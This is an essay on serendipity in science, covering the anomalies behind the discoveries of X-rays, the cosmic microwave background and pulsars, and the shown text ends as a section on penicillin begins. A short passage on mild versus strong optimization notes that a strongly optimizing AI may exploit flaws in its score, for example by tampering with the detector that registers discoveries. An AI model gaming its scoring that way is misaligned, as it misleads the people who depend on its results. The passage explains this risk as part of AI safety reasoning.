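# Serendipitous discovery and the recognition of anomalies as a route to scientific breakthroughs

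## What serendipity, anomalies and mild optimization mean

Serendipity is finding something valuable without looking for it, partly by accident and partly by good judgement. Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science use the word when a researcher working on one thing gets an unexpected result, takes it seriously, and ends up with new knowledge. The usual examples are X-rays, penicillin, the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) and pulsars (spinning stars whose radio signals reach Earth as regular pulses).

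Much of the literature is about how such discoveries happen and how common they are. A more practical question is whether it would be enough for a laboratory to run a great many ordinary experiments and have a person or program that is very good at noticing odd results. The alternative is that breakthroughs need a search that pushes hard towards extreme outcomes.

### From Walpole to Merton

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter to his friend Horace Mann dated 28 January 1754, which *The Invention of Serendipity* (The Paris Review, 2016) reprints. He took the word from a fairy tale about three travelling princes of Serendip who kept discovering things they were not looking for, by "accidents and sagacity". One prince worked out that a mule blind in its right eye had recently travelled the same road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left side,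 where it was worse. Word Histories (2017) points out that the animal in the original tale was a camel. In Walpole's second example, Lord Shaftesbury was dining at the Lord Chancellor's house when he saw how respectfully Mrs Hyde's mother treated her, and realized that Mrs Hyde had married the Duke of York.

In both stories, someone observes something by accident and uses sagacity to draw an inference from it. Walpole added that finding something one is looking for does not count as serendipity.

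The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in 1945 and defined it more tightly in 1948. His "serendipity pattern" is the experience of observing an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum that prompts a new theory or the extension of an old one. Foster and Ellis (2014) explain what he meant by each adjective in *Serendipity and its study*. The datum is unanticipated when research designed to test one hypothesis yields an observation that bears on theories not in question at the start. It is anomalous when it seems inconsistent with prevailing theory or with other established facts. It is strategic when it has implications for general theory. An odd reading from a broken thermometer may be unanticipated and anomalous, but it isn't strategic because it has no such implications.

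Merton also thought Walpole's restriction was too narrow for science, because researchers often find what they are looking for by accident. He wrote in his private notes that there are degrees of serendipity.

### Types and mechanisms

Those notes became the starting point for the most careful classification of serendipity so far. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2017) built a database of 118 examples from Merton's archive, added hundreds more from the literature, and sorted them into four types by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and what sort of problem the discovery solved.

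In Walpolian serendipity, someone trying to solve one problem solves a different one. In 1897, Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization when he found that cell-free yeast extract could turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. This showed that fermentation did not need whole cells, and the study of enzymes developed from this finding.

Mertonian serendipity includes a case that Walpole ruled out, where people solve the problem they were working on in an unexpected way. Charles Goodyear had spent about ten years trying to make rubber stable across temperatures when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove and hardened into the material he wanted. Some writers call this "pseudo-serendipity" and don't count it as serendipity. The philosopher Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, would count it because Goodyear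 wasn't using the stove at that moment to test a hypothesis about heating rubber.

The other two types begin without a target. In what Yaqub calls Bushian serendipity, the research solves a problem that already exists. The name comes from Vannevar Bush, who wrote the blueprint for American science policy after the Second World War. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, went back and tasted everything on his workbench, and found saccharin. Stephanian serendipity, named after the economist Paula Stephan, produces a solution before anyone has posed the problem. Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that it cracked but kept its shape, because a dried film of cellulose nitrate held the pieces together. He later heard about people injured by flying glass in car accidents and used his discovery to make safety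 glass.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Fahlberg's research looks untargeted unless one knows that a sugar import company set up and maintained the programme. Goodyear's accident looks Bushian on its own, but the decade of work before it makes it Mertonian. Still, two of the four types arise in research with a definite goal, so serendipity is not the opposite of directed work, and Yaqub warns against treating it as an automatic argument for undirected science.

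Because the types don't explain how an unexpected result comes to light, Yaqub also proposes four mechanisms. He thinks each is necessary to some degree, but none is likely to be sufficient alone.

- **Theory-led.** A clear expectation makes a deviation conspicuous. The chemists who discovered uranium fission had asked a sharp question, whether irradiating uranium produces radium. Against that question the barium they actually found was very hard to ignore.
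- **Observer-led.** Much depends on who is looking, with what habits and what instruments. Many scientists had operated on the African frog whose skin contains magainin, a substance that kills microbes, but only Michael Zasloff noticed it.
- **Error-borne.** Deviations from procedure let new effects in. Many laboratories had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were less tidy and put their plates sometimes near a window and sometimes not, and so found that daylight changes the survival rate. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness".
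- **Network-emergent.** Other people supply the missing piece. Peter Agre was trying to isolate a blood-group protein when a second protein kept turning up in his tests. He first took it for a contaminant or a breakdown product. His old haematology professor suggested that it might be a channel through the cell membrane, which Agre then proved.

Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible and did not check them against the historical record. The examples show what scientists and writers mean when they call a discovery serendipitous, but they cannot be used to estimate how often each type occurs.

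### A label given in hindsight

Serendipitous discoveries are hard to count because nobody can call an event serendipitous until its value is known, a point central to Copeland's account. Her best example comes from a 1958 study by the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox. Two medical scientists, Dr Thomas and Dr Kellner, separately noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears flopped after an injection of the enzyme papain. Both were surprised and thought the effect worth pursuing. Thomas eventually discovered what papain does to the cartilage of the ear, while Kellner's work went in other directions. Although their original observations hardly differed, only Thomas's became serendipity, and Barber and Fox called Kellner's case "serendipity lost". They list several things that can interfere with following up such an observation, including a shortage of rabbits, assumptions about what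 cartilage is like, and the pull of a rival project.

We know about Kellner only because Thomas succeeded. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, call this a "publication bias" in serendipity stories, since people tell these stories when they end well. The published estimates they collect, from about 8% to 33%, therefore measure only the share of successful discoveries that involved a lucky accident. Someone deciding whether to pursue odd results needs to know what share of them would be worth pursuing.

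The share of discoveries that come from surprises can stay the same while the share of surprises that lead to discoveries varies widely. If a field makes 60 discoveries in a year and 10 of them come from surprises, about 17% of its discoveries are serendipitous. That is true whether its researchers met 1,000 surprising results that year, so that one in 100 led to a discovery, or 100,000, so that one in 10,000 did.

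It is also unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low. Scientific papers leave out dead ends and accidents, and Yaqub suggests that some researchers don't mention luck because they fear looking less competent. Both omissions make serendipity seem rarer than it is. But a grant proposal states what the applicant thought would win funding, which may differ from what they expected to find, so a historian who takes it at face value can mistake an expected result for a surprise.

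### Anomalies, outliers and artefacts

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the observer's theory or experience led them to expect. The bacteria that the pathologist Robin Warren saw in samples of stomach tissue were an anomaly because specialists believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Someone without that belief would have found nothing odd about the slide. Yaqub makes the strong claim that without some contrast to theory, an event is mere chance. Expectations also change, so a result that startled its first observer becomes routine once the field has absorbed the discovery.

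Ross and colleagues observe that an improbable event must still be familiar enough for the observer to make sense of it.

In statistics, an outlier is a value that lies far from the rest of its data set, although people often use the word to mean an anomaly. One can find outliers from the numbers alone. Many are no surprise, because any large sample will contain a few extreme values and a good theory predicts roughly how many. An anomaly need not involve an extreme value. Agre's second protein was strange because it appeared so regularly, in all types of cells. A method for picking out extreme values will therefore miss some anomalies, because finding those requires some idea of what should have happened.

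An artefact is an apparent effect that comes from the instrument, procedure or analysis rather than the thing under study. Artefacts and real anomalies look alike at first, and the simplest way to try to tell them apart is to repeat the experiment. Copeland recounts how the virologist Patrick Lee let a graduate student run an experiment that Lee expected to show nothing interesting. The result was surprising, and because repeating the experiment took few resources, the laboratory could rule out error and coincidence. The work pointed to a possible use of the reovirus against cancer. Repetition exposes a one-off slip, but a contaminated reagent or a badly calibrated detector will give the same false result every time. The researcher then has to change the apparatus or ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

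A recognizer, meaning the person or program that decides which results deserve follow-up, can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary result or an artefact as a real anomaly. It can also dismiss a real anomaly as contamination in the sample, as Agre at first did. A recognizer that flags results more readily will miss fewer anomalies but waste more work on false alarms. How much waste a laboratory can bear depends on the resources needed to repeat an experiment.

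### Occurrence, recognition and development

Ross and colleagues say that the discovery of pulsars needed three things: an accidental observation, someone to mark it as noteworthy, and someone with the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. The same three stages apply to serendipitous discoveries in general. During occurrence, the unexpected result happens or is recorded. During recognition, someone notices it, rules out an artefact and judges it worth pursuing. During development, deliberate work turns it into established knowledge or a usable product.

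The process can break down at any of these points. The antimicrobial substance was present every time a scientist operated on a frog, but nobody recognized it until Zasloff. Kellner recognized that the floppy ears were interesting but never finished developing the observation. One person's recognition also may not be enough. Scott, a master's student, reported that a secretion from the pancreas controls sugar metabolism, which is the function of insulin. His supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before publication, then wrote to Scott years later to accept much of the blame.

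Copeland objects to dividing discoveries in this way. Some historians split the story of lithium, a treatment for mania, into a lucky observation (the drug made guinea pigs lethargic) and a planned clinical trial. She replies that the guinea pigs mattered to psychiatry only because of the trial, so the luck cannot be located in the first part alone. Accidents can also happen late. Warren's colleague Barry Marshall tried for months to grow the stomach bacteria in a laboratory that threw out its culture plates after 48 hours if nothing had grown. The bacteria appeared only when somebody left the plates in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend. These cases are reasons not to look for a single serendipitous moment. The division is still useful for asking what kind of effort each stage takes, which is how it is used here. By most accounts the effort is very unequal. The philosopher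 Thomas Nickles, whom Copeland quotes, argues that much or most of what we call "the discovery" happens in the years of reworking after the famous event.

### Rare events and standing phenomena

Occurrence itself comes in two forms, and they make very different demands on anyone who hopes to find things by casting a wide net.

Sometimes the unexpected result depends on a rare event, such as a spore of the right mould landing on a plate of the right bacteria. If the event has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, this is about 63% after 10,000 trials and about 95% after 30,000. The only ways to raise this chance are to run more trials or to make the event more likely in each trial.

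A standing phenomenon is always present for any adequate instrument to record. The cosmic microwave background, for example, reaches every antenna on Earth, and a sensitive enough receiver detects it on the first attempt, while repeating the measurement with a cruder one does not help. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, argues more generally that discoveries labelled serendipitous commonly followed the first use of a powerful new tool, as when an improved microscope revealed cells, and that other researchers with the same tool could have found the same thing. On that view, luck affects who makes a discovery and roughly when, much more than whether anyone makes it. However, the sample includes only successes, so it cannot show how many powerful new tools turned up nothing unexpected.

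Discovering a standing phenomenon that instruments can already detect is limited mainly by whether anyone recognizes it. Centauri Dreams, a website about astronomy and spaceflight, gives the example of gravitational lensing, in which the mass of a galaxy cluster bends the light of more distant galaxies into arcs. It asks how many pictures of such arcs astronomers had catalogued before anyone understood what they were. If each observer has a probability *r* of recognizing the phenomenon, the formula above gives the effect of adding observers, with *r* in place of *p*. But the assumption of independence is much harder to believe here, because people who learned from the same textbooks share expectations and tend to overlook the same things, so a hundred similar observers may do little better than one.

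The effect of daylight on irradiated bacteria is an intermediate case. The effect was always there, and any laboratory with an ultraviolet lamp and a window could have found it, but careful researchers missed it because they never varied the light. Repeating the standard experiment more times under the same light would not have revealed it.

### Mild and strong optimization

The remaining terms come from AI safety research. To optimize is to choose actions by how well they score on some goal. The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which a trusted source, such as ordinary laboratory researchers, would choose each possible action. Given a new compound, most chemists would dissolve it, heat it and measure its spectrum, a few would try something eccentric, and almost none would take certain other actions. Mild optimization improves on this distribution while staying close to it.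 One design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the trusted source might do. Strong optimization selects for extreme scores, even among actions the trusted source would almost never choose. The difference matters to safety researchers because the score people write down for a machine rarely captures everything they want. Among ordinary actions, a high score usually goes with a good result, but the top score may belong to an action that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as tampering with the detector that registers discoveries. A mild optimizer gives up some performance to keep its risks closer to those of the trusted source.

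Serendipity is relevant to this trade-off because, in many of the stories, an ordinary action had a remarkable result. Fahlberg was doing routine chemistry, Bénédictus dropped a flask, and Warren was examining tissue samples as he did every working day. None of them had to search through very improbable actions to get those results. But an ordinary first action doesn't show how much optimization the later work required, and the stories that survive are the ones in which that work went well. We therefore need to ask separately whether each of the three stages, occurrence, recognition and development, needs strong optimization.

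## Three discoveries in physics and astronomy: X-rays, the cosmic microwave background and pulsars

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson the cosmic microwave background in 1964–65, and Jocelyn Bell and Antony Hewish pulsars in 1967. Each time, other people had already recorded the phenomenon, on a photographic plate or a radar screen for example, without realizing what it was. Failure to recognize the phenomenon therefore probably delayed each discovery.

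As early as 1968, in *Pulsars*, Maran and Cameron called the discovery of pulsars an accident and compared it to Penzias and Wilson's discovery. They also cited an earlier case, in which Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin picked up radio bursts from Jupiter while studying the Crab Nebula.

### X-rays

In the autumn of 1895 Röntgen, a physics professor at Würzburg, was experimenting with cathode rays. These rays cross a glass tube when an experimenter pumps out most of the air and applies a high voltage. Nobody yet knew that they were streams of electrons. According to Glasser's *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays* (1931), Röntgen began studying them because earlier workers had left many riddles unsolved.

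On 8 November Röntgen covered a tube with black cardboard and darkened the room completely. When he ran the tube, a small piece of card painted with barium platinocyanide, a fluorescent chemical, glowed faint green with a dark line of shadow across it. He should have seen nothing, because the cardboard blocked sunlight, ultraviolet and the light of an electric arc, and cathode rays barely travel through air. On Lenard's figures, which Röntgen quoted, one centimetre of air removes more than 95% of them. Röntgen could still see the glow with the screen two metres from the tube.

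The details of that first evening are second-hand. Glasser relies mainly on a speech that the physicist Sylvanus Thompson gave in London two years later, and thinks it agrees with what people close to Röntgen remembered. He rejects two rival stories, one in which a key in a book showed up on a photographic plate and one in which a laboratory servant saw the glow first. We know much more about what Röntgen did next because he described it himself.

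In a lecture in January 1896, which Glasser reports, Röntgen said that after trying wood, paper and books he still believed he "was the victim of deception". He had already traced the glow to the covered tube and ruled out the rest of the high-voltage circuit. He then switched from looking at a screen to exposing photographic plates, which gave him a record that didn't depend on his eyes. When he took a picture through a laboratory door and found unexplained light strips on the plate, he dismantled the door and discovered that strips of white lead holding the panels together had absorbed the rays.

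Röntgen, in *On a New Kind of Rays*, describes how he then compared the rays with every kind he knew:

- **Penetration.** The screen lit up behind a book of a thousand pages and behind two packs of cards. Aluminium 15 mm thick weakened the glow a good deal, and 1.5 mm of lead practically stopped it. When he held his hand in front of the screen, he saw the shadow of its bones.
- **Bending by a prism.** Prisms filled with water and carbon disulphide shifted ordinary light by 10 mm and 20 mm. They did not shift the new rays at all, which made ultraviolet light an unlikely explanation.
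- **Bending by a magnet.** Cathode rays swerve in a magnetic field. The new rays went straight on, even in very strong fields.
- **Origin.** Röntgen used a magnet to move the spot where the cathode rays hit the glass inside the tube, and the new rays then came from the new spot. He concluded that the cathode rays produce X-rays where they strike the glass, but that the two are different things.

Röntgen submitted the paper on 28 December, 50 days after he first saw the effect. He had told his wife in November, but his two assistants learned of the discovery only when he announced it. He guessed that the rays were lengthwise vibrations in the ether, which turned out to be wrong. He had recognized a new phenomenon and shown that it was real without being able to explain it.

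Glasser insists that the discovery was no accident, since Röntgen was looking for new phenomena in a promising field, but he allows that the glance at the screen was accidental. Röntgen himself said that he found "by accident" that the rays went through black paper. These statements are compatible, because Röntgen came upon the effect by luck but needed skill to recognize it.

Anyone who ran a good discharge tube at a high enough voltage produced X-rays, so many people had done so before 1895. Glasser names William Crookes, Arthur Goodspeed, Eugen Goldstein and Lenard among scientists who had made similar observations and forgotten about them until Röntgen's announcement. By the usual account, Crookes found that photographic plates stored near his tubes were fogged, and he blamed the manufacturer. In February 1890 Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, photographed electric sparks with William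 Jennings, then demonstrated some Crookes tubes while a few unused plates lay nearby. One of these plates later showed two dark discs, probably the shadows of coins. Neither man could explain the discs, and they put the plate away. In 1896 they looked at it again and realized that they had taken an X-ray picture almost six years earlier. In his paper, Röntgen warned against leaving boxes of unexposed plates near the tube, so the fogging that Crookes had blamed on the manufacturer was by then a known effect of the rays.

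### The cosmic microwave background

Penzias and Wilson worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, which had built a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna to receive signals bounced off Echo, a large aluminized balloon in orbit. When the satellite work ended, the two men used the antenna for astronomy. According to Physics Today's *and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978), they aimed to measure radio waves from the halo of gas around our galaxy.

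Radio astronomers normally measure a source by subtracting the signal from an empty patch of sky next to it. That doesn't work for a halo that surrounds the observer, because no patch of sky is empty. Penzias therefore built a reference source cooled by liquid helium, whose own noise he knew accurately, and he and Wilson switched the receiver by hand between this "cold load" and the antenna. This method could also detect a background that is equally bright in every direction, which cancels out when astronomers subtract one patch of sky from another.

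Radio engineers express noise as a temperature. A reading of 4 K means as much noise as an object four degrees above absolute zero would give off. Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, measured 6.7 K with the antenna pointing straight up. They could account for 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 0.9 K from the antenna itself and the ground behind it:

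6.7 − 2.3 − 0.9 = 3.5 K

The remaining excess was 3.5 K, with an uncertainty of 1.0 K. It was the same in every direction they tried, had no polarization, and did not change between July 1964 and April 1965.

Penzias and Wilson assumed that something was wrong with the horn and spent about a year looking for the fault. To measure the atmosphere's contribution, they tilted the antenna. At 60 degrees from the vertical it points through twice as much air, so the atmospheric part doubles while everything else stays the same. To find out how much ground radiation leaked in from behind, they put a small transmitter at ten places on the ground and turned the antenna through full circles. They cleaned and realigned the joints and taped over the seams with aluminium. According to EBSCO's reference entry on the discovery, they also pointed the horn at New York City and saw no change, which ruled out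 human-made noise. They even evicted a pair of pigeons from the antenna and cleaned out the droppings, which the published letter doesn't mention, but the excess noise remained.

By the spring of 1965, Penzias and Wilson trusted their result but could not explain it. A few miles away at Princeton University, the physicist Robert Dicke and his group had predicted that a hot early universe would have left radiation that still fills space, and had begun building a receiver to look for it. Burke, the co-discoverer of the Jupiter bursts, had by then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Cosmic Microwave Background* (2015) credits him with sending Penzias a preprint of the prediction by Jim Peebles, a member of Dicke's group. Penzias telephoned Dicke, who was having lunch with his team. According to *The Discovery of the CMB*, a set of university lecture notes, Dicke hung up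 and told the others that they had been scooped.

The two groups published side by side. Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965) set out the cosmology, while Penzias and Wilson reported the measurement and mentioned the Princeton idea in one sentence, as a possible explanation. *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) calls the Bell Labs pair's work an "observation" because they were not thinking about cosmology at all. Recognition was split between the groups, since Penzias and Wilson established that the excess was real and the Princeton group saw why it mattered. Two of the Princeton physicists, Roll and Wilkinson, confirmed the excess the next year at a different wavelength.

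Andrew McKellar was the first person to record the radiation, more than twenty years earlier and by a different method. Cyanogen molecules in the gas between the stars absorb starlight at particular wavelengths. Each molecule can spin only at certain fixed rates, and radiation in the surrounding space keeps a few of them in the first spinning state. The ratio of spinning to non-spinning molecules therefore indicates the temperature of the radiation. In 1941 McKellar used spectra taken by Walter Adams to calculate a temperature of 2.3 K. He doubted that "temperature" meant much in such thin gas, and went on to study comets.

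Adams thought starlight could explain the figure. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had calculated that all the starlight in space carries as much energy as the radiation from a body at about 3 K, and Adams remarked on the excellent agreement. The agreement was a coincidence, and nobody noticed that at 2.64 mm, the wavelength cyanogen responds to, Eddington's starlight amounts to a temperature of only about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

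In 1948 George Gamow's colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted from theory that there would be leftover radiation at about 5 K. They asked radio astronomers whether anyone could measure it and were told that it was impossible. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who knew both Gamow's theory and McKellar's number, told Gamow that the number ruled the theory out. But *A Century of Cosmology* points out that Alpher and Herman's published calculation was compatible with the number.

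Radio measurements in the 1950s and early 1960s came closer still. In 1955 Émile Le Roux surveyed the sky from Nançay in France and found very uniform emission at 3 ± 2 K. In 1957 Tigran Shmaonov, a graduate student at the Pulkovo Observatory in the Soviet Union, reported 4 ± 3 K using a horn antenna. *Cosmology* (2026) adds that he carefully studied the possible sources of noise and stressed that the signal did not depend on direction or time. He published in a Soviet journal of instruments and experimental methods, which cosmologists were unlikely to read.

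In 1961 Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, was calibrating the system that Penzias and Wilson would later use when he found an excess of 3.3 K that he couldn't account for. Two Soviet theorists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, cited his paper in 1964 in a review of Gamow's theory. They were looking for the cosmic microwave background, but they thought Ohm had attributed the excess to the atmosphere, when it was what remained after he had subtracted the atmosphere's contribution. They therefore took a detection of the radiation as evidence against it. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) puts the misreading down to a mistranslation.

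### Pulsars

Hewish, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, wanted to find quasars, which are very bright, distant objects that look like points in the sky. Radio waves from a small source flicker as they pass through the wind of particles from the Sun, much as stars twinkle and planets don't. A telescope that could follow rapid flickering would pick quasars out. *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979) describes the array that Hewish designed and Bell Burnell helped build as a doctoral student. It had more than 2,000 aerials strung between over a thousand posts, covered four and a half acres, took two years to build and cost about £15,000.

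Bell Burnell ran the telescope from July 1967 and analysed its output by eye. Its pens produced 96 feet of paper chart every day. The group chose not to use a computer at first, partly because people are good at recognizing different kinds of signals and it was hard to program a machine to do this. After a few hundred feet of chart, she could tell flickering quasars from radio interference. Then she noticed a bit of what she called "scruff", which looked like neither. In lecture slides, she put its length at about half a centimetre in the 120 metres of chart for one scan of the sky, or roughly one part in 24,000.

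She then remembered having seen it before, coming from the same patch of sky. The stars return to the same position every 23 hours and 56 minutes, four minutes sooner than the Sun, and human activity mostly follows a 24-hour day, so a signal that recurs on this "sidereal" schedule probably comes from beyond the solar system. Manchester (2018), in *50 Years of Pulsars!*, dates the first recorded appearance to 6 August and regards the sidereal return, which Bell noticed later that month, as the real moment of discovery.

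Bell had to run the chart faster to see the scruff in more detail. From about the start of November she went to the telescope every day to make fast recordings, but for weeks she recorded only receiver noise. The source reappeared on the one day she skipped to attend a lecture. On about 28 November she finally recorded the signal, a series of pulses about one and a third seconds apart.

Hewish's first reaction was that the pulses must be man-made, which Bell Burnell calls very sensible in the circumstances. Nothing as large as a star was known to pulse so fast. The group worked through the alternatives over the next six weeks:

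- **Interference.** They considered and ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits, and reflections from a large corrugated metal building next to the array. Other astronomers also keep sidereal time, so Hewish wrote to nearby observatories to ask whether they were transmitting.
- **Faulty equipment.** Two colleagues, Paul Scott and Robin Collins, picked up the pulses with a different telescope and different receivers.
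- **Distance.** Gas between the stars delays low radio frequencies more than high ones, so the spread in arrival times shows how much gas a pulse has crossed. John Pilkington measured it and placed the source far outside the solar system but within our galaxy, at around 200 light years.
- **An artificial source.** Signals from a planet would arrive slightly faster and then slightly slower as the planet went round its star. Hewish timed the pulses for several weeks and found only the effect of the Earth's own orbit.

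The last test was partly serious. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, reconstructs the period from letters and later recollections, which don't always agree. He finds that some of the senior members seriously considered an alien civilization for about three weeks, and that Hewish and the group's leader, Martin Ryle, met on 21 December to discuss how to announce one.

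Bell walked in on that meeting and went home cross. After supper she returned to her charts and saw some scruff in a completely different part of the sky. A few hours later, in the freezing cold, she got the telescope to work properly for five minutes and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. This second source was strong evidence against an alien signal, because two civilizations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth in the same odd way at the same time. She found two more sources after Christmas. *Nature* received the paper on 9 February 1968, six months after the first trace. The paper suggested that the pulses came from vibrating neutron stars, the tiny collapsed cores of dead stars. Astronomers soon decided that the stars were spinning instead.

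In the same summer Charles Schisler, a US Air Force sergeant, was watching for ballistic missiles at a radar station at Clear, Alaska, when he saw a return that behaved like neither a missile nor ordinary interference. He had been a bomber navigator and knew how to steer by the stars, so when it reappeared after 23 hours and 56 minutes he knew it came from space. His commander wasn't interested, but Schisler drove for hours to a library in his spare time, found a catalogue of radio sources, and matched his signal to the Crab Nebula, the remains of an exploded star that astronomers later found to contain a pulsar. He logged about a dozen such sources, but the work was secret and he spoke about it publicly only in 2007. Astronomers who have seen his logs believe he detected the Crab pulsar, according to Physics Today's *Air force had early warning of pulsars* (2007).

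Someone may have seen a pulsar by eye. *Radio Pulsars in Binary Systems* (2009) recounts how a woman looking at the Crab Nebula through a University of Chicago telescope noticed its light behaving strangely. The observatory's astronomer told her it was ordinary atmospheric twinkling.

### The case for a recognition bottleneck

| | X-rays | Microwave background | Pulsars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aim | Study cathode rays | Measure radio waves from the galaxy's halo | Find quasars |
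| Unexpected result | Glowing screen near a covered tube | 3.5 K of unexplained noise | Half a centimetre of odd trace |
| First suspicion | Self-deception | Faulty antenna | Man-made interference |
| Time to a submitted paper | 50 days | About a year | Six months |
| Earlier records | Crookes; Goodspeed and Jennings | McKellar; Le Roux; Shmaonov; Ohm | Schisler |

None of the three discoveries required a rare event or an unusual experiment. The microwave background and pulsars were there all along, and suitable discharge tubes produced X-rays whenever anyone ran them at a high enough voltage. Röntgen's work with these tubes was normal physics in 1895, and calibrating an antenna is routine radio engineering.

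Shortly after Röntgen's announcement, the Harvard philosopher Hugo Münsterberg, whom Glasser quotes, concluded that such chances are everywhere but few people can use them. If twenty observers record a phenomenon and only one recognizes it, doubling the number of observers would bring the discovery forward somewhat, but teaching the original twenty what to look for would bring it forward much more.

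The argument assumes that the earlier observers had enough evidence to recognize the discovery. One test of this is whether an expert who already knew the answer could have made the claim from the same data.

### Were the earlier instruments good enough?

The equipment needed to discover X-rays was already common. Röntgen wrote that an ordinary Hittorf, Crookes or Lenard tube would do, and the effect was strong enough to see across a room. Laboratories all over the world already had the tubes, so they were experimenting with the rays within weeks, and Glasser collected over a thousand scientific articles from 1896 alone. Goodspeed and Jennings could have repeated their exposure at any time in 1890, with or without a coin on the plate.

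The radio measurements of the microwave background available in 1957 were too uncertain to justify announcing that the sky glows at 4 K, although the claim would have been right. Le Roux's 3 ± 2 K is only one and a half times its uncertainty, and Shmaonov's 4 ± 3 K is even weaker. Weighting the two by their precision gives about 3.3 ± 1.7 K, which is still only twice the uncertainty, and that calculation generously treats the errors as random and independent. Penzias and Wilson's 3.5 ± 1.0 K was the first result precise enough to support a firm claim. Their horn antenna helped because it picked up less than 1 K of heat from the ground, where an ordinary radio telescope might pick up 20 or 30 K. Penzias and Wilson read even Ohm's paper as supporting only an upper limit.

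*The Discovery of the CMB* suggests that Le Roux and Shmaonov may have widened their error bars because they kept finding about 3 K too much and assumed their equipment was at fault. If so, the wide error bars were partly a result of failing to recognize the signal, so they can't fully excuse that failure. This is a guess, and confirming it would require their working notes.

The same excuse does not apply to the neglect of McKellar's measurement. Within seven months of the 1965 announcement, astronomers had shown that the cyanogen lines gave the same temperature as the Bell Labs horn antenna. They could do this quickly because McKellar's method was sound. The connection was missed earlier because nobody after 1948 compared his temperature with Alpher and Herman's prediction and noticed that they were close. Hoyle did compare it with Gamow's theory, but he drew the wrong conclusion.

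The objection is mostly right about pulsars. *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture* (2025) notes that some pulsars are fairly strong radio sources, and that astronomers missed them only because their telescopes weren't designed to detect pulses. A receiver that averages its signal over many seconds turns a train of pulses into a slight, steady hiss. Hewish's array had unusually fast recorders because he needed them for the flickering. Schisler's radar filtered out steady signals, which made the Crab conspicuous, but his screens weren't set up to show a train of pulses. Notes on his 2007 talk, *Charles Schisler, radio astronomer of 1967, and his Messier Objects type list* (2007), say that even an astronomer who knew all about pulsars could only have concluded that something in the Crab was varying quickly, though this would certainly have prompted a closer look.

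The timing is also evidence against the idea that a failure to recognize the signal delayed the discovery of pulsars. Schisler and Bell were observing in the same summer, so his detection did not go neglected for long before her discovery. Bell picked out the scruff within about two months of a suitable telescope starting to run. The lack of such an instrument had held up the discovery until then, which fits the broader claim that such discoveries tend to follow new tools.

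Recognition was the main obstacle to discovering X-rays, and also the microwave background if we count from McKellar's work. For the radio measurements of the background and for pulsars, instruments mattered at least as much. Recognition also took more than an alert observer. Röntgen had to devise his magnet and prism tests, Bell needed a faster recorder, and Penzias and Wilson needed a telephone call to learn what their signal might be.

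### Looking back from a success

We know about these precursors because somebody later succeeded. After 1896, anyone with an unexplained photographic plate had a reason to dig it out, and after 1965, historians had a reason to read a Soviet instruments journal from 1957. Nobody has searched the same journals for other small excesses that engineers couldn't explain, most of which were presumably caused by bad joints, stray heat from the ground and calibration errors. Ross and colleagues describe the same bias in serendipity stories generally, and here it affects which missed discoveries we hear about.

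The time needed to check an anomaly matters because ignoring one is often the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that one unexplained excess in 200 reflects something new, and that each takes two people a year to track down, as the Bell Labs one did. A laboratory that pursued all of them would need 400 person-years per discovery, and a sensible manager might well tell its engineers to ignore them. If each check took ten minutes, all 200 would take about 33 hours. Thompson thought Röntgen had needed only a few minutes to trace the glow to the tube. Crookes and Ohm had both encountered the phenomenon that others later discovered, but Crookes's failure to test a few plates is harder to defend than Ohm's failure to spend a year investigating 3.3 K.

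We also can't identify the people who recorded a phenomenon until someone recognizes it, so the known precursors leave out any discoveries still unnoticed in old data.

According to Bell Burnell's account, after finding her first four pulsars she went back through several miles of chart to look for scruff she had overlooked. She found a number of faintly possible candidates, but none as definite as the first four.

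## Penicillin, from a contaminated plate to a medicine

Discovering penicillin seems to have taken more luck than discovering X-rays, the microwave background or pulsars, because a particular mould had to land on a plate of bacteria at the right moment. Penicillin is an antibiotic, a substance made by one microbe that kills others or stops them growing. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came across it at St Mary's Hospital in London in 1928. Doctors had no injectable form until the 1940s, when a team at Oxford purified it and American laboratories learned to make it in bulk.

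### What Fleming reported

In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, Fleming (1929) reports that he was studying variants of staphylococcus, a group of bacteria that cause boils and wound infections, and had left some culture plates on his bench. He opened them from time to time to examine them, which let in microbes from the air. Around one large colony of mould, the staphylococcus colonies had turned transparent and were dissolving. Fleming grew the mould in broth and found that the filtered liquid, which he named penicillin, stopped many dangerous bacteria from growing.

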